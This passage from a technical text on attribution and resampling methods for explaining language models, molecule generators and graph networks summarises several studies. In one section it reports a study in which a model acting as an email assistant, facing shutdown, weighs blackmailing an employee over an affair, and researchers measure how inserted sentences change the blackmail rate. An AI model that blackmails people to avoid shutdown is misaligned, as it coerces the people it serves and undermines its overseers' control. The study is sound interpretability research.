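Language models that write out their reasoning before answering also generate step by step, and each sentence can be treated as a step. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek in *Thought Anchors*. They chose 10 hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences.

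For each sentence, they generated 100 completions with the sentence kept and 100 in which the model wrote a new one. A new sentence often paraphrases the original, so they counted a replacement as different only if its similarity to the original, measured with vectors that represent meaning, was below the median for all pairs of sentences. This filter serves the same purpose as excluding the original action in the molecule builder. It also leaves fewer than 100 completions in the replacement arm, which increases the sampling error. If 30 remain, the bound rises from 0.07 to 0.10.

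Mathematics problems can have many different wrong answers, so Bogdan and colleagues compared whole distributions of answers:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ is its replacement, $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from", and $A$ and $A'$ are the final answers with the original and with the replacement. Unlike a difference in means, this divergence has no sign, so it can't distinguish a sentence that helps from one that harms. Chance also pushes its estimate above zero. With 100 completions per arm and an outcome split about evenly between yes and no, the estimate averages about 0.01 even when the two distributions are identical.

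Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt scored higher than those that recalled facts or did calculations. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its thirteenth sentence began converting the number to decimal. The share of correct completions then rose sharply. An older test, which forces the model to answer immediately after each sentence, missed this change because the model hadn't yet done the calculation it had just planned.

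Bogdan and colleagues also estimated direct effects between sentences. They blocked the network from attending to one sentence while it processed the rest of the recorded text, and measured how much its predictions changed. The results correlated positively with those from resampling for 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, since resampling measures total effects and blocking measures direct ones. Blocking also puts the network in a condition that did not occur in training. Bogdan and colleagues list this as a limitation, and resampling avoids it.

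A follow-up, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), compared resampled steps with steps that researchers insert. In one scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that it will be shut down and finds evidence of an affair it could use for blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that might deter blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some by hand, took some from another model, and took others from the same model in a different run. They obtained the rest by having the model continue from the insertion point many times and keeping a sentence with the intended meaning.

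The sentences inserted from outside hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail, but the resampled ones had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated it. The next table shows what happened in the text immediately after the insertion, as a percentage of cases. The whistleblowing column comes from a related scenario, and the last column from mathematics problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored / changed the plan | Whistleblowing: ignored / changed the plan | Mathematics: ignored / changed the plan |
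| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by hand | 24.5 / 64.7 | 14.0 / 78.5 | 9.2 / 64.7 |
| Another model | 26.1 / 64.2 | 25.7 / 70.5 | 24.2 / 49.9 |
| Same model, different run | 27.6 / 62.0 | 17.8 / 77.8 | 22.5 / 48.6 |
| Resampled in place | 11.4 / 67.4 | 7.1 / 87.4 | 32.3 / 55.1 |

In the first two scenarios, the model ignored resampled sentences least often, but in mathematics it ignored them most often, and hand-written sentences changed the plan more. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. Resampled sentences may also be more specific than "I'm not sure", so part of their effect could come from their content rather than their source.

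The results are good evidence that a step's source can greatly change its measured effect, but they don't support a general rule about the direction of the change. For a molecule builder, the counterpart of a hand-written sentence is an action that the mask permits but the policy would rarely choose. Its score may differ from a natural alternative's, but this is an inference from results on text.

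Macar and colleagues also tried a design that spreads the sampling over many records. They had a model judge whether to interview job applicants and generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of eight CVs. They resampled only once from each sentence, then grouped similar sentences and averaged their effects. Sentences reminding the model that the question was only whether to interview the person raised the rate of "yes" by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the CV. The averages describe a type of step, so they can't explain a single decision. The comparison also lets the model write the same sentence again, which shrinks the measured effects of sentences it was likely to write.

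### Holding the sampling noise fixed

Two resampling runs can differ even if nothing has changed. In the first softmax example, Stop, "add carbon" and "add oxygen" had logits of 2, 1 and 0 and probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Two independent draws differ 49 per cent of the time.

The *Gumbel-max trick* separates the randomness from the model. For each action, the program draws a random number $g_i$ from a fixed distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, and chooses the action with the highest total:

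$$a = \arg\max_i\,(l_i + g_i)$$

This gives exactly the softmax probabilities. If the noise is 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1, the totals are 2.3, 1.9 and 0.1, and the builder stops. If a change to the molecule raises the carbon logit to 2, as before, the same noise gives carbon a total of 2.9, and the builder adds a carbon. Over many draws, this change alters 22 per cent of the choices if the noise stays fixed, always in favour of carbon. With fresh noise, 57 per cent of the choices differ, mostly by chance.

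A mask is easy to include, because an action with a logit of $-\infty$ is never chosen. After resampling a step, one can reuse the original noise for all later steps, so that a later choice changes only if its logits have changed enough. This differs from estimating a direct effect, which requires reusing the later choices themselves. Reusing the noise leaves the average total effect the same but can make the estimate more precise. If the outcomes in the two arms have a correlation of 0.8, the largest possible standard error with 100 pairs falls from 0.07 to 0.03.

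Usually nobody has saved the noise used to generate a text, so Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, infer it afterwards by sampling noise that would have produced the recorded text. They stress that an intervention concerns what usually happens after a change, while a counterfactual concerns what would have happened in this particular run.

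The two can give different scores. Suppose the toy builder made chloropyridine. The total effect of choosing pyridine is 0.4, averaged over all noise. But 70 per cent of the noise leads to chlorine on pyridine, and 40 per cent leads to chlorine on both pyridine and benzene. Given that the builder chose chlorine, the molecule would have failed on benzene with a probability of 0.4/0.7, or 0.57. The same step in the same record has a total effect of 0.4, a fixed-noise effect of 0.57 and a direct effect of 1.

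The fixed-noise value depends on an assumption about how the system turns noise into choices, which can't be tested from the outputs. Other ways of turning noise into choices give the same probabilities but pair the runs differently. In the toy example, the value could be anything from 0.14 to 0.57. If a system samples with the Gumbel-max trick and saves its noise, the assumption holds. Otherwise, it is better to treat fixed noise as a way to reduce sampling error and report the average.

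Reusing noise also requires labels that still make sense after the change. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the method to rewrite students' work. It recovers the noise behind a text, changes the target score in the prompt and replays the noise. An adjustable setting controls how closely the new text should follow the old. A language model has the same list of tokens at every position, so the noise can always be reused. In a molecule builder, though, "attach to atom 6" may refer to a different atom after the change, or to none.

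### Steps that come back, and steps with no alternative

A generator can restore what the resampling removed. Suppose a step adds a methyl group, and 90 per cent of the molecules completed from there pass a test. If the generator makes a different choice at that step, it still adds the methyl group later in 80 per cent of runs, and 90 per cent of those pass too. Of the runs that never add it, 30 per cent pass. The pass rate without the step is 78 per cent, so the step scores only 0.12. This is the correct score for the step, because the generator would usually have added the methyl group anyway, but it is a poor measure of the methyl group's own effect.

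Macar and colleagues address this with two measures. *Resilience* counts how many times they must resample before a sentence's content stops reappearing. The second measure is a score that uses only the completions in which the content never returns, which in the methyl example would give 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. In the blackmail scenario, the ordinary score was similar for all types of sentence, but the second score was clearly higher for sentences that made plans. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling and had divergences of about 0.001 to 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero with samples of this size. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether the models care about self-preservation.

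Keeping only the completions without the content can also mislead. The builder may leave out the methyl group mainly when it has already added another group, and that other group may be why the molecule fails. Attributing the 0.6 to the missing methyl group would then be a mistake. To check, one could use a mask to block the methyl group in every run, although this would add a constraint the builder didn't have before.

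Steps that the generator was nearly certain to take are hard to resample for a different reason. If an action has a probability of 0.999, ordinary sampling needs about 100,000 draws to produce 100 alternatives. A molecule generator can instead exclude the action and renormalise the remaining probabilities. This is harder with sentences, because excluding one wording leaves many others with the same meaning. Either way, the alternatives lead to states that the generator rarely reaches and that training may hardly have covered.

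Resampling is also more informative when the outcome varies, so Bogdan and colleagues selected problems that the model sometimes got wrong, and Macar and colleagues chose a model with inconsistent hiring decisions. Once the outcome is settled, later steps score close to zero. In the hiring study, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a "no" 99 per cent of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

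If the mask permits only one action, there is no alternative to sample and the score is undefined. Software should report it as missing, because a zero would suggest that the step had no influence. Measuring the effect of a forced step requires changing the rule that forced it, as Le did with field names.

Resampling one step at a time can also miss an effect that many steps share. Macar and colleagues took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint made a model more likely to give a particular wrong answer, and selected reasoning that never mentioned the hint. They copied the first few sentences of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint, let the model finish 100 times, and repeated this with more and more sentences. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, so each sentence would get a low score even though together they carried the hint's influence. Bogdan and colleagues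 note that their own method doesn't fully handle a related case, where any one of several steps would have been enough.

### Many routes to the same molecule

A step's score also depends on when the generator took it. Starting from a single carbon and adding one atom at a time, a builder can reach diethyl ether by three routes:

- `C` → `CC` → `CCO` → `CCOC` → `CCOCC`
- `C` → `CO` → `CCO` → `CCOC` → `CCOCC`
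- `C` → `CO` → `COC` → `CCOC` → `CCOCC`

The first route adds the oxygen to a chain of two carbons, and the other two add it to a single carbon. Suppose we score the oxygen step by how much it raises the chance that the finished molecule contains an ether, and that 80 per cent of completions contain one after the oxygen is added. If the builder skips the oxygen at the single carbon, it still has many chances to add one later, and perhaps 50 per cent of the results contain an ether. If it skips the oxygen after two carbons, perhaps only 20 per cent do. The oxygen step then scores 0.6 on the first route and 0.3 on the other two, although the final molecule and its oxygen are the same.

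This matters for a GFlowNet because training fixes how often it produces each molecule but can leave undetermined how often it uses each route to that molecule. Training by trajectory balance uses a *backward policy*, which gives a probability to each possible last step of a partial object. If training is perfect, the product of these probabilities along a route back to the start is the probability that the molecule came from that route. One can therefore sample routes to the same molecule and average the scores. If the first route accounted for half of the cases, the oxygen step would average 0.45.

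That average describes the decision to add an oxygen. It would change if someone trained an equally accurate GFlowNet with a different backward policy, but the oxygen's contribution to the molecule's solubility would stay the same. A chemist should compare finished molecules to learn how the oxygen affects solubility, and resample the step to learn why the generator took that path.

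## What do valid perturbations cost, and how can the results be checked?

A score is easier to interpret when every altered molecule, program or game position is valid, but requiring validity has drawbacks. Some parts can't be removed, some can't be changed alone, the choice of substitute affects the score, and the model's behaviour on invalid inputs goes untested.

### What validity costs

A chess position without a king is illegal, and the Java method `int size() { return n; }` doesn't compile without its only `return` statement. We can't score these parts by deleting them, but we can change them. Moving the king to another square tests how much its location matters, provided the new position is legal. Changing the statement to `return 0;` tests how much it matters that the method returns `n`. Neither edit tests the effect of removing the part entirely, though a chess engine never has to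 evaluate a legal position without a king.

A valid edit to one part can force a change in another, so one score covers both. For example, replacing the oxygen in diethyl ether with nitrogen gives diethylamine, whose nitrogen carries a hydrogen that the oxygen didn't have. The score then mixes the effect of changing the element with the effect of adding the hydrogen. Trying several substitutes helps separate these effects. Sulphur forms two bonds, as oxygen does, so it adds no hydrogen. Nitrogen with a methyl group also avoids the hydrogen, but it adds a carbon. Where no edit separates two changes, the score should be reported for both together.

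Parts can be coupled inside the network too. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes two ways to remove a bond from a graph network. *Structural deletion* takes the bond out of the graph and recalculates everything that depends on the graph. *Message suppression* keeps the bond but blocks the messages along it. Suppose an atom has three neighbours, and the network gives each neighbour's message a weight of 1/3. Deleting two of the bonds raises the third message's weight to 1, whereas suppressing their messages leaves it at 1/3. The deletion score therefore also includes the effect of changing the remaining message's weight.

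The score reflects the biases of whatever source supplies the substitutes. A list of rules contains only the swaps its author thought of. An infill model is biased toward common groups. If it sometimes puts the removed part back, the score also shrinks, as it does when a resampled step repeats the original action. Excluding the original part prevents this shrinkage but leaves the model's other biases in place.

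One can at least limit how much those preferences matter. If two sources choose among the same substitutes with probabilities $q$ and $r$, their average scores satisfy

$$|\text{score}_q - \text{score}_r| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |q_k - r_k|\,\big(f_{\max} - f_{\min}\big)$$

where $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$ are the model's highest and lowest outputs among the altered objects. For toluene, one source chose hydrogen, fluorine and chlorine equally often, and another chose hydrogen eight times in ten. The bound is 0.47 × 0.71, or 0.33, and the actual difference was 0.20. If the model gives similar outputs for all the substitutes, the source hardly matters. Reporting the score for each substitute separately lets readers apply their own weights.

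Requiring every variant to parse can also hide real behaviour, because code models often receive unfinished prompts. If a user pauses after `total = sum(xs`, the requirement excludes even the original prompt, so the explanation can't show how the model responds to the missing bracket. For prompts, recorded editing sessions would be a better source of variants, because they contain the kinds of incomplete or broken code that users produce.

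Another remedy is to train the model on the altered inputs. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa so that masked tokens became normal inputs, and reported no loss of performance on 16 datasets. But the resulting explanations describe the fine-tuned model, so they are most useful if people deploy that model.

### Planting a rule

Nobody knows the correct attribution for most real tasks, but researchers can create a task with a known rule. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) wrote 16 rules about chemical groups and used them to label real molecules. They balanced the data so that every combination of present and absent groups was equally common. They then trained two types of graph network on the labels and used integrated gradients to score the atoms.

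The table gives results for four of the rules. The attribution AUC is the AUROC from the WOMBAT tests, here for separating atoms named in the rule from other atoms, with the signs reversed for groups that must be absent. The classification AUC is the AUROC for separating positive from negative molecules.

| Rule | Graph convolution: classification | Graph convolution: attribution | Message passing: classification | Message passing: attribution |
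| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phenyl | 0.995 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Naphthalene and no primary amine | 0.999 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

To find out whether the attribution method or the network was at fault, McCloskey and colleagues edited atoms with unexpectedly high scores. One molecule satisfied the rule in the last row, and the network gave it a probability of 0.97. After they changed some ring atoms and inserted a carbon next to the amine, the molecule still satisfied the rule, but its probability fell to 0.20. They found at least one such failure for every rule without a high attribution score, so the networks had not fully learned those rules despite their near-perfect accuracy.

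These failures are strong evidence against the networks but weaker evidence for the atom scores, because the researchers chose the edits by hand and don't report how often similar edits to low-scoring atoms fooled the network. They also trained the network on the zero baseline, labelled positive and negative equally often. The start of the path was therefore a normal input, but the points between it and the molecule were not.

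The method can also test a hypothesis about real data. One hypothesis is that molecules need a benzene ring joined by two carbons to a charged nitrogen to bind to the protein ADRB2. McCloskey and colleagues relabelled an existing dataset according to this hypothesis and trained a network on it. The network classified the held-out molecules perfectly, but the attribution AUC was 0.11 because only the charged nitrogen consistently received credit. When a molecule was edited so that it no longer fitted the pattern, the network still gave it a probability of 0.995. The network could classify the molecules in this dataset correctly using a simpler rule.

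A planted rule therefore gives a known correct attribution only if the network follows the rule. WOMBAT guaranteed this by setting the weights by hand. Researchers using a trained network should first test the network with valid edits that keep the rule satisfied and valid edits that break it, and score the attributions only if the network responds correctly to both.

### Comparing with random edits

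When no rule is known, one can compare the effect of editing the highest-scoring parts with the effect of making edits of the same kind and size to randomly chosen parts. The SynFlowNet study did not include this control.

In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) used it to test explanations of graph classifiers. For each attribution method, they removed a growing share of the edges, starting with those the method ranked highest. They then fine-tuned the network on the reduced graphs and measured how far its accuracy fell. Removing random edges lowered accuracy more than removing the edges ranked highest by integrated gradients, occlusion and three other methods. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) also found many cases in which a network's built-in explanations were no more faithful than random graphs.

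The fine-tuning helps separate the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar input. On MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, Amara and colleagues removed 90 per cent of the edges, starting with those known to matter. Accuracy fell by 0.25 without fine-tuning and by 0.18 with it. On these figures, unfamiliar graphs caused about a quarter of the original drop. But the paper elsewhere gives the drop after fine-tuning as 28 per cent, so the size of the correction is uncertain.

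Random removal is also a strong baseline. Suppose a class depends on a ring of five edges, and removing any one edge breaks the ring. Removing 30 per cent of the graph's edges at random breaks it with a probability of about $1 - 0.7^5$, or 0.83, so even a perfect ranking can't do much better. Small edits give a clearer comparison. Fine-tuning also produces a different network, so the test measures whether useful information remains in the graph, which may differ from the information the original network used.

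### Correcting for unfamiliar graphs

The usual test of a graph explanation, called *fidelity*, runs the original network on a reduced graph without fine-tuning. One version removes the explanation and measures how much the probability of the predicted class falls. A poor result may mean only that the network can't handle the reduced graph, as *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) points out. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) reports that evaluations often still neglect this problem.

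Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, propose removing only a random fraction of the explanation:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha,+} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(Y \mid G) - P(Y \mid G - E_\alpha)\big]$$

Here $G$ is the graph, $Y$ is the class and $E_\alpha$ contains each edge of the explanation with probability $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary fidelity. Zheng and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 and averaged over 50 samples. A companion measure keeps the whole explanation and 90 per cent of the other edges, whereas its ordinary version keeps only the explanation.

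To test the correction, they started from explanations known to be correct and made them progressively worse by removing correct edges and adding wrong ones. Fidelity should fall as the explanation gets further from the truth, so the ideal rank correlation between fidelity and distance from the truth is −1. These are some of the results for two types of network, GCN and GIN.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary fidelity | Robust fidelity |
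| --- | --- | --- |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 |
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 |
| GCN, BA-2motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The correction's effect ranges from none to a complete change of ranking, even on the same dataset. In the last row, both measures rank the explanations backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this type of network generalises poorly on that task. They also acknowledge that fidelity still favours explanations that are too large, even after the correction. *F-Fidelity* (2024) reports good results for a related measure on images, time series and text, again using explanations degraded by known amounts.

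Robust fidelity keeps the altered graphs close to the originals but doesn't make them valid. In MUTAG, the explanation can be a nitro group with only two bonds between its nitrogen and oxygens. Removing each bond with a probability of 0.1 leaves the molecule unchanged 81 per cent of the time, which keeps the inputs close to the original but makes the measured effect small. When a bond is removed, the method doesn't check whether the resulting molecule is chemically valid.

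A different approach keeps the explanation and generates new surroundings for it. *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a generator to do this while searching for the explanation. The paper measures how far the resulting graphs are from real ones using three statistics, including how many connections each atom has. For MUTAG, the total distance was 1.032 for the correct explanation alone and 0.317 for the generated graph. The method's explanations matched the known motifs with an AUC of 0.977, versus 0.863 for the best earlier method.

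The generated graphs are therefore much closer to the training data, and the explanations improve. But matching the statistics doesn't guarantee valid valences, so a generated graph can still be an impossible molecule. The generator is also learned, so its biases affect which substitutes it produces.

### A second source and an untrained network

If the same infill model produces the scores and supplies the edits that test them, its preferences can make the scores look better than they are. A fairer design produces a ranking with each of two edit sources, tests both rankings on edits from both sources, and checks whether each ranking wins only on edits from its own source.

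Di Mauro and colleagues used this design with structural deletion and message suppression as the two kinds of edit. They built rankings with integrated gradients for 11 combinations of dataset and network. In nine of them, each ranking did better when tested with the kind of edit used to build it. Treating the two directions of each bond as one unit raised the count to all 11. For another type of network, where theory predicts no difference between the two kinds of edit, the results agreed to within 0.00001, so a programming error is unlikely to have caused the pattern.

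Neither kind of edit guarantees a valid molecule, so the study supports the design but does not measure how much two sources of valid substitutes would disagree. One could score each part of a molecule twice, first with substitutes from an infill model and then with substitutes from a chemist's replacement rules. A part that scores highly both times is a safer finding than one that scores highly only once.

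Another check uses an untrained network to test whether the maps depend on what the network learned. It keeps the network's design, replaces the trained weights with random ones, recomputes the maps for the same objects and compares the new rankings with the originals. The check should be repeated with several sets of random weights. If the rankings hardly change, the map may mainly reflect the input and the network's design. Ranks are better than raw scores for this comparison because the untrained network's outputs may be on a different scale. Similar rankings make the map weak evidence of what the network learned, although the map could still be right, since the trained network might happen to rely on the same atoms.

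The SynFlowNet study applied this control to its probes but not to its saliency maps. Di Mauro and colleagues compared their two kinds of edit on untrained networks and found differences in a logit of up to 0.605 for one common design and 0.715 for another, so a network's design alone can make the results depend on the kind of edit.

### Equivalent drawings of a molecule

A chemist can draw the same molecule in several ways, for example by placing a mobile hydrogen on a different atom. An attribution shouldn't depend on the drawing. One can test this by computing an attribution map for each equivalent drawing, matching the atoms across drawings and comparing how the maps rank them. Rewriting a program without changing its behaviour provides a similar test for code.

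Guidotti and Puglioli ran the test on 10,000 pairs of strings that share an International Chemical Identifier (InChI), a standard code for a molecule's identity. They used integrated gradients and compared the atom rankings with *Kendall's tau*, the share of atom pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical.

For predicting toxicity in clinical trials, the median tau was 0.96 with a simpler network and 0.95 with a more complex one. For predicting activity against HIV, the medians were 0.78 and 0.68. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.68 means that 16 per cent of atom pairs switch order when the drawing changes. In the worst tenth of comparisons for the more complex HIV network, tau was 0.35 or lower, so at least about a third of atom pairs switched.

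Some of this instability comes from the network, not the attribution method. For the HIV task, the predicted probability varied by more than 30 percentage points between equivalent drawings for over 10 per cent of the molecules. A faithful map should change when the prediction changes that much. The figures may also be higher than for typical molecules, because the pairs came from the million strings whose molecules had the most alternative versions in the database.

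Guidotti and Puglioli address the problem by describing atoms and bonds in a way that is almost always the same for equivalent drawings. The rankings then agree almost perfectly, but only because the network receives the same input. They stress that a consistent explanation isn't necessarily a good one. For example, a method that gave every carbon a score of 1 and every other atom 0 would be highly consistent but useless.

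### Choosing a method for two models

The right combination depends on the question. The table gives one combination for a molecule builder like SynFlowNet and another for the code model that wrote `matrix_power` because the mask blocked `matrix_rank`.

| | Molecule builder | Constrained code model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Why did it stop instead of carrying out a particular reaction? | Why did it write `matrix_power` instead of `linalg.matrix_rank`? |
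| Explained quantity | Log-odds of Stop against that reaction | Log-odds of the two complete names under the deployed mask |
| Perturbation | Swap a starting compound for a similar one from the catalogue | Replace the name of the function being written with several neutral names |
| Validity check | The builder's reactions lead to the new molecule, and both actions are still permitted | The prompt resembles what users type, and both outputs exist in the installed library |
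| Control | Swaps of the same size elsewhere in the molecule | The same edits with the mask switched off |

For the builder, using log-odds avoids any effect of the mask, and changing a starting compound and repeating the reactions keeps the molecule reachable. Suppose swaps at high-scoring groups change the log-odds by 0.9 on average. If matched swaps elsewhere change them by 0.8, the chemist has learned very little from the map. A change of only 0.2 would indicate that the map reflects something specific to the high-scoring groups. Repeating the maps with an untrained network would test whether they depend on training.

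The code model's error has to be measured over whole names, because no single token's score explains it. Masking raised the log-odds of `matrix_power` against `linalg.matrix_rank` from −4.56 to 1.05.

Replacing the function's name shows what the prompt contributed to this. The prompt doesn't have to parse, but the new names should be ones a programmer might use. If a neutral name lowers the log-odds of `matrix_power` with the mask on and raises them with the mask off, the original name hinted at the correct function. It led to the wrong one only because it made the model start with `matrix`.
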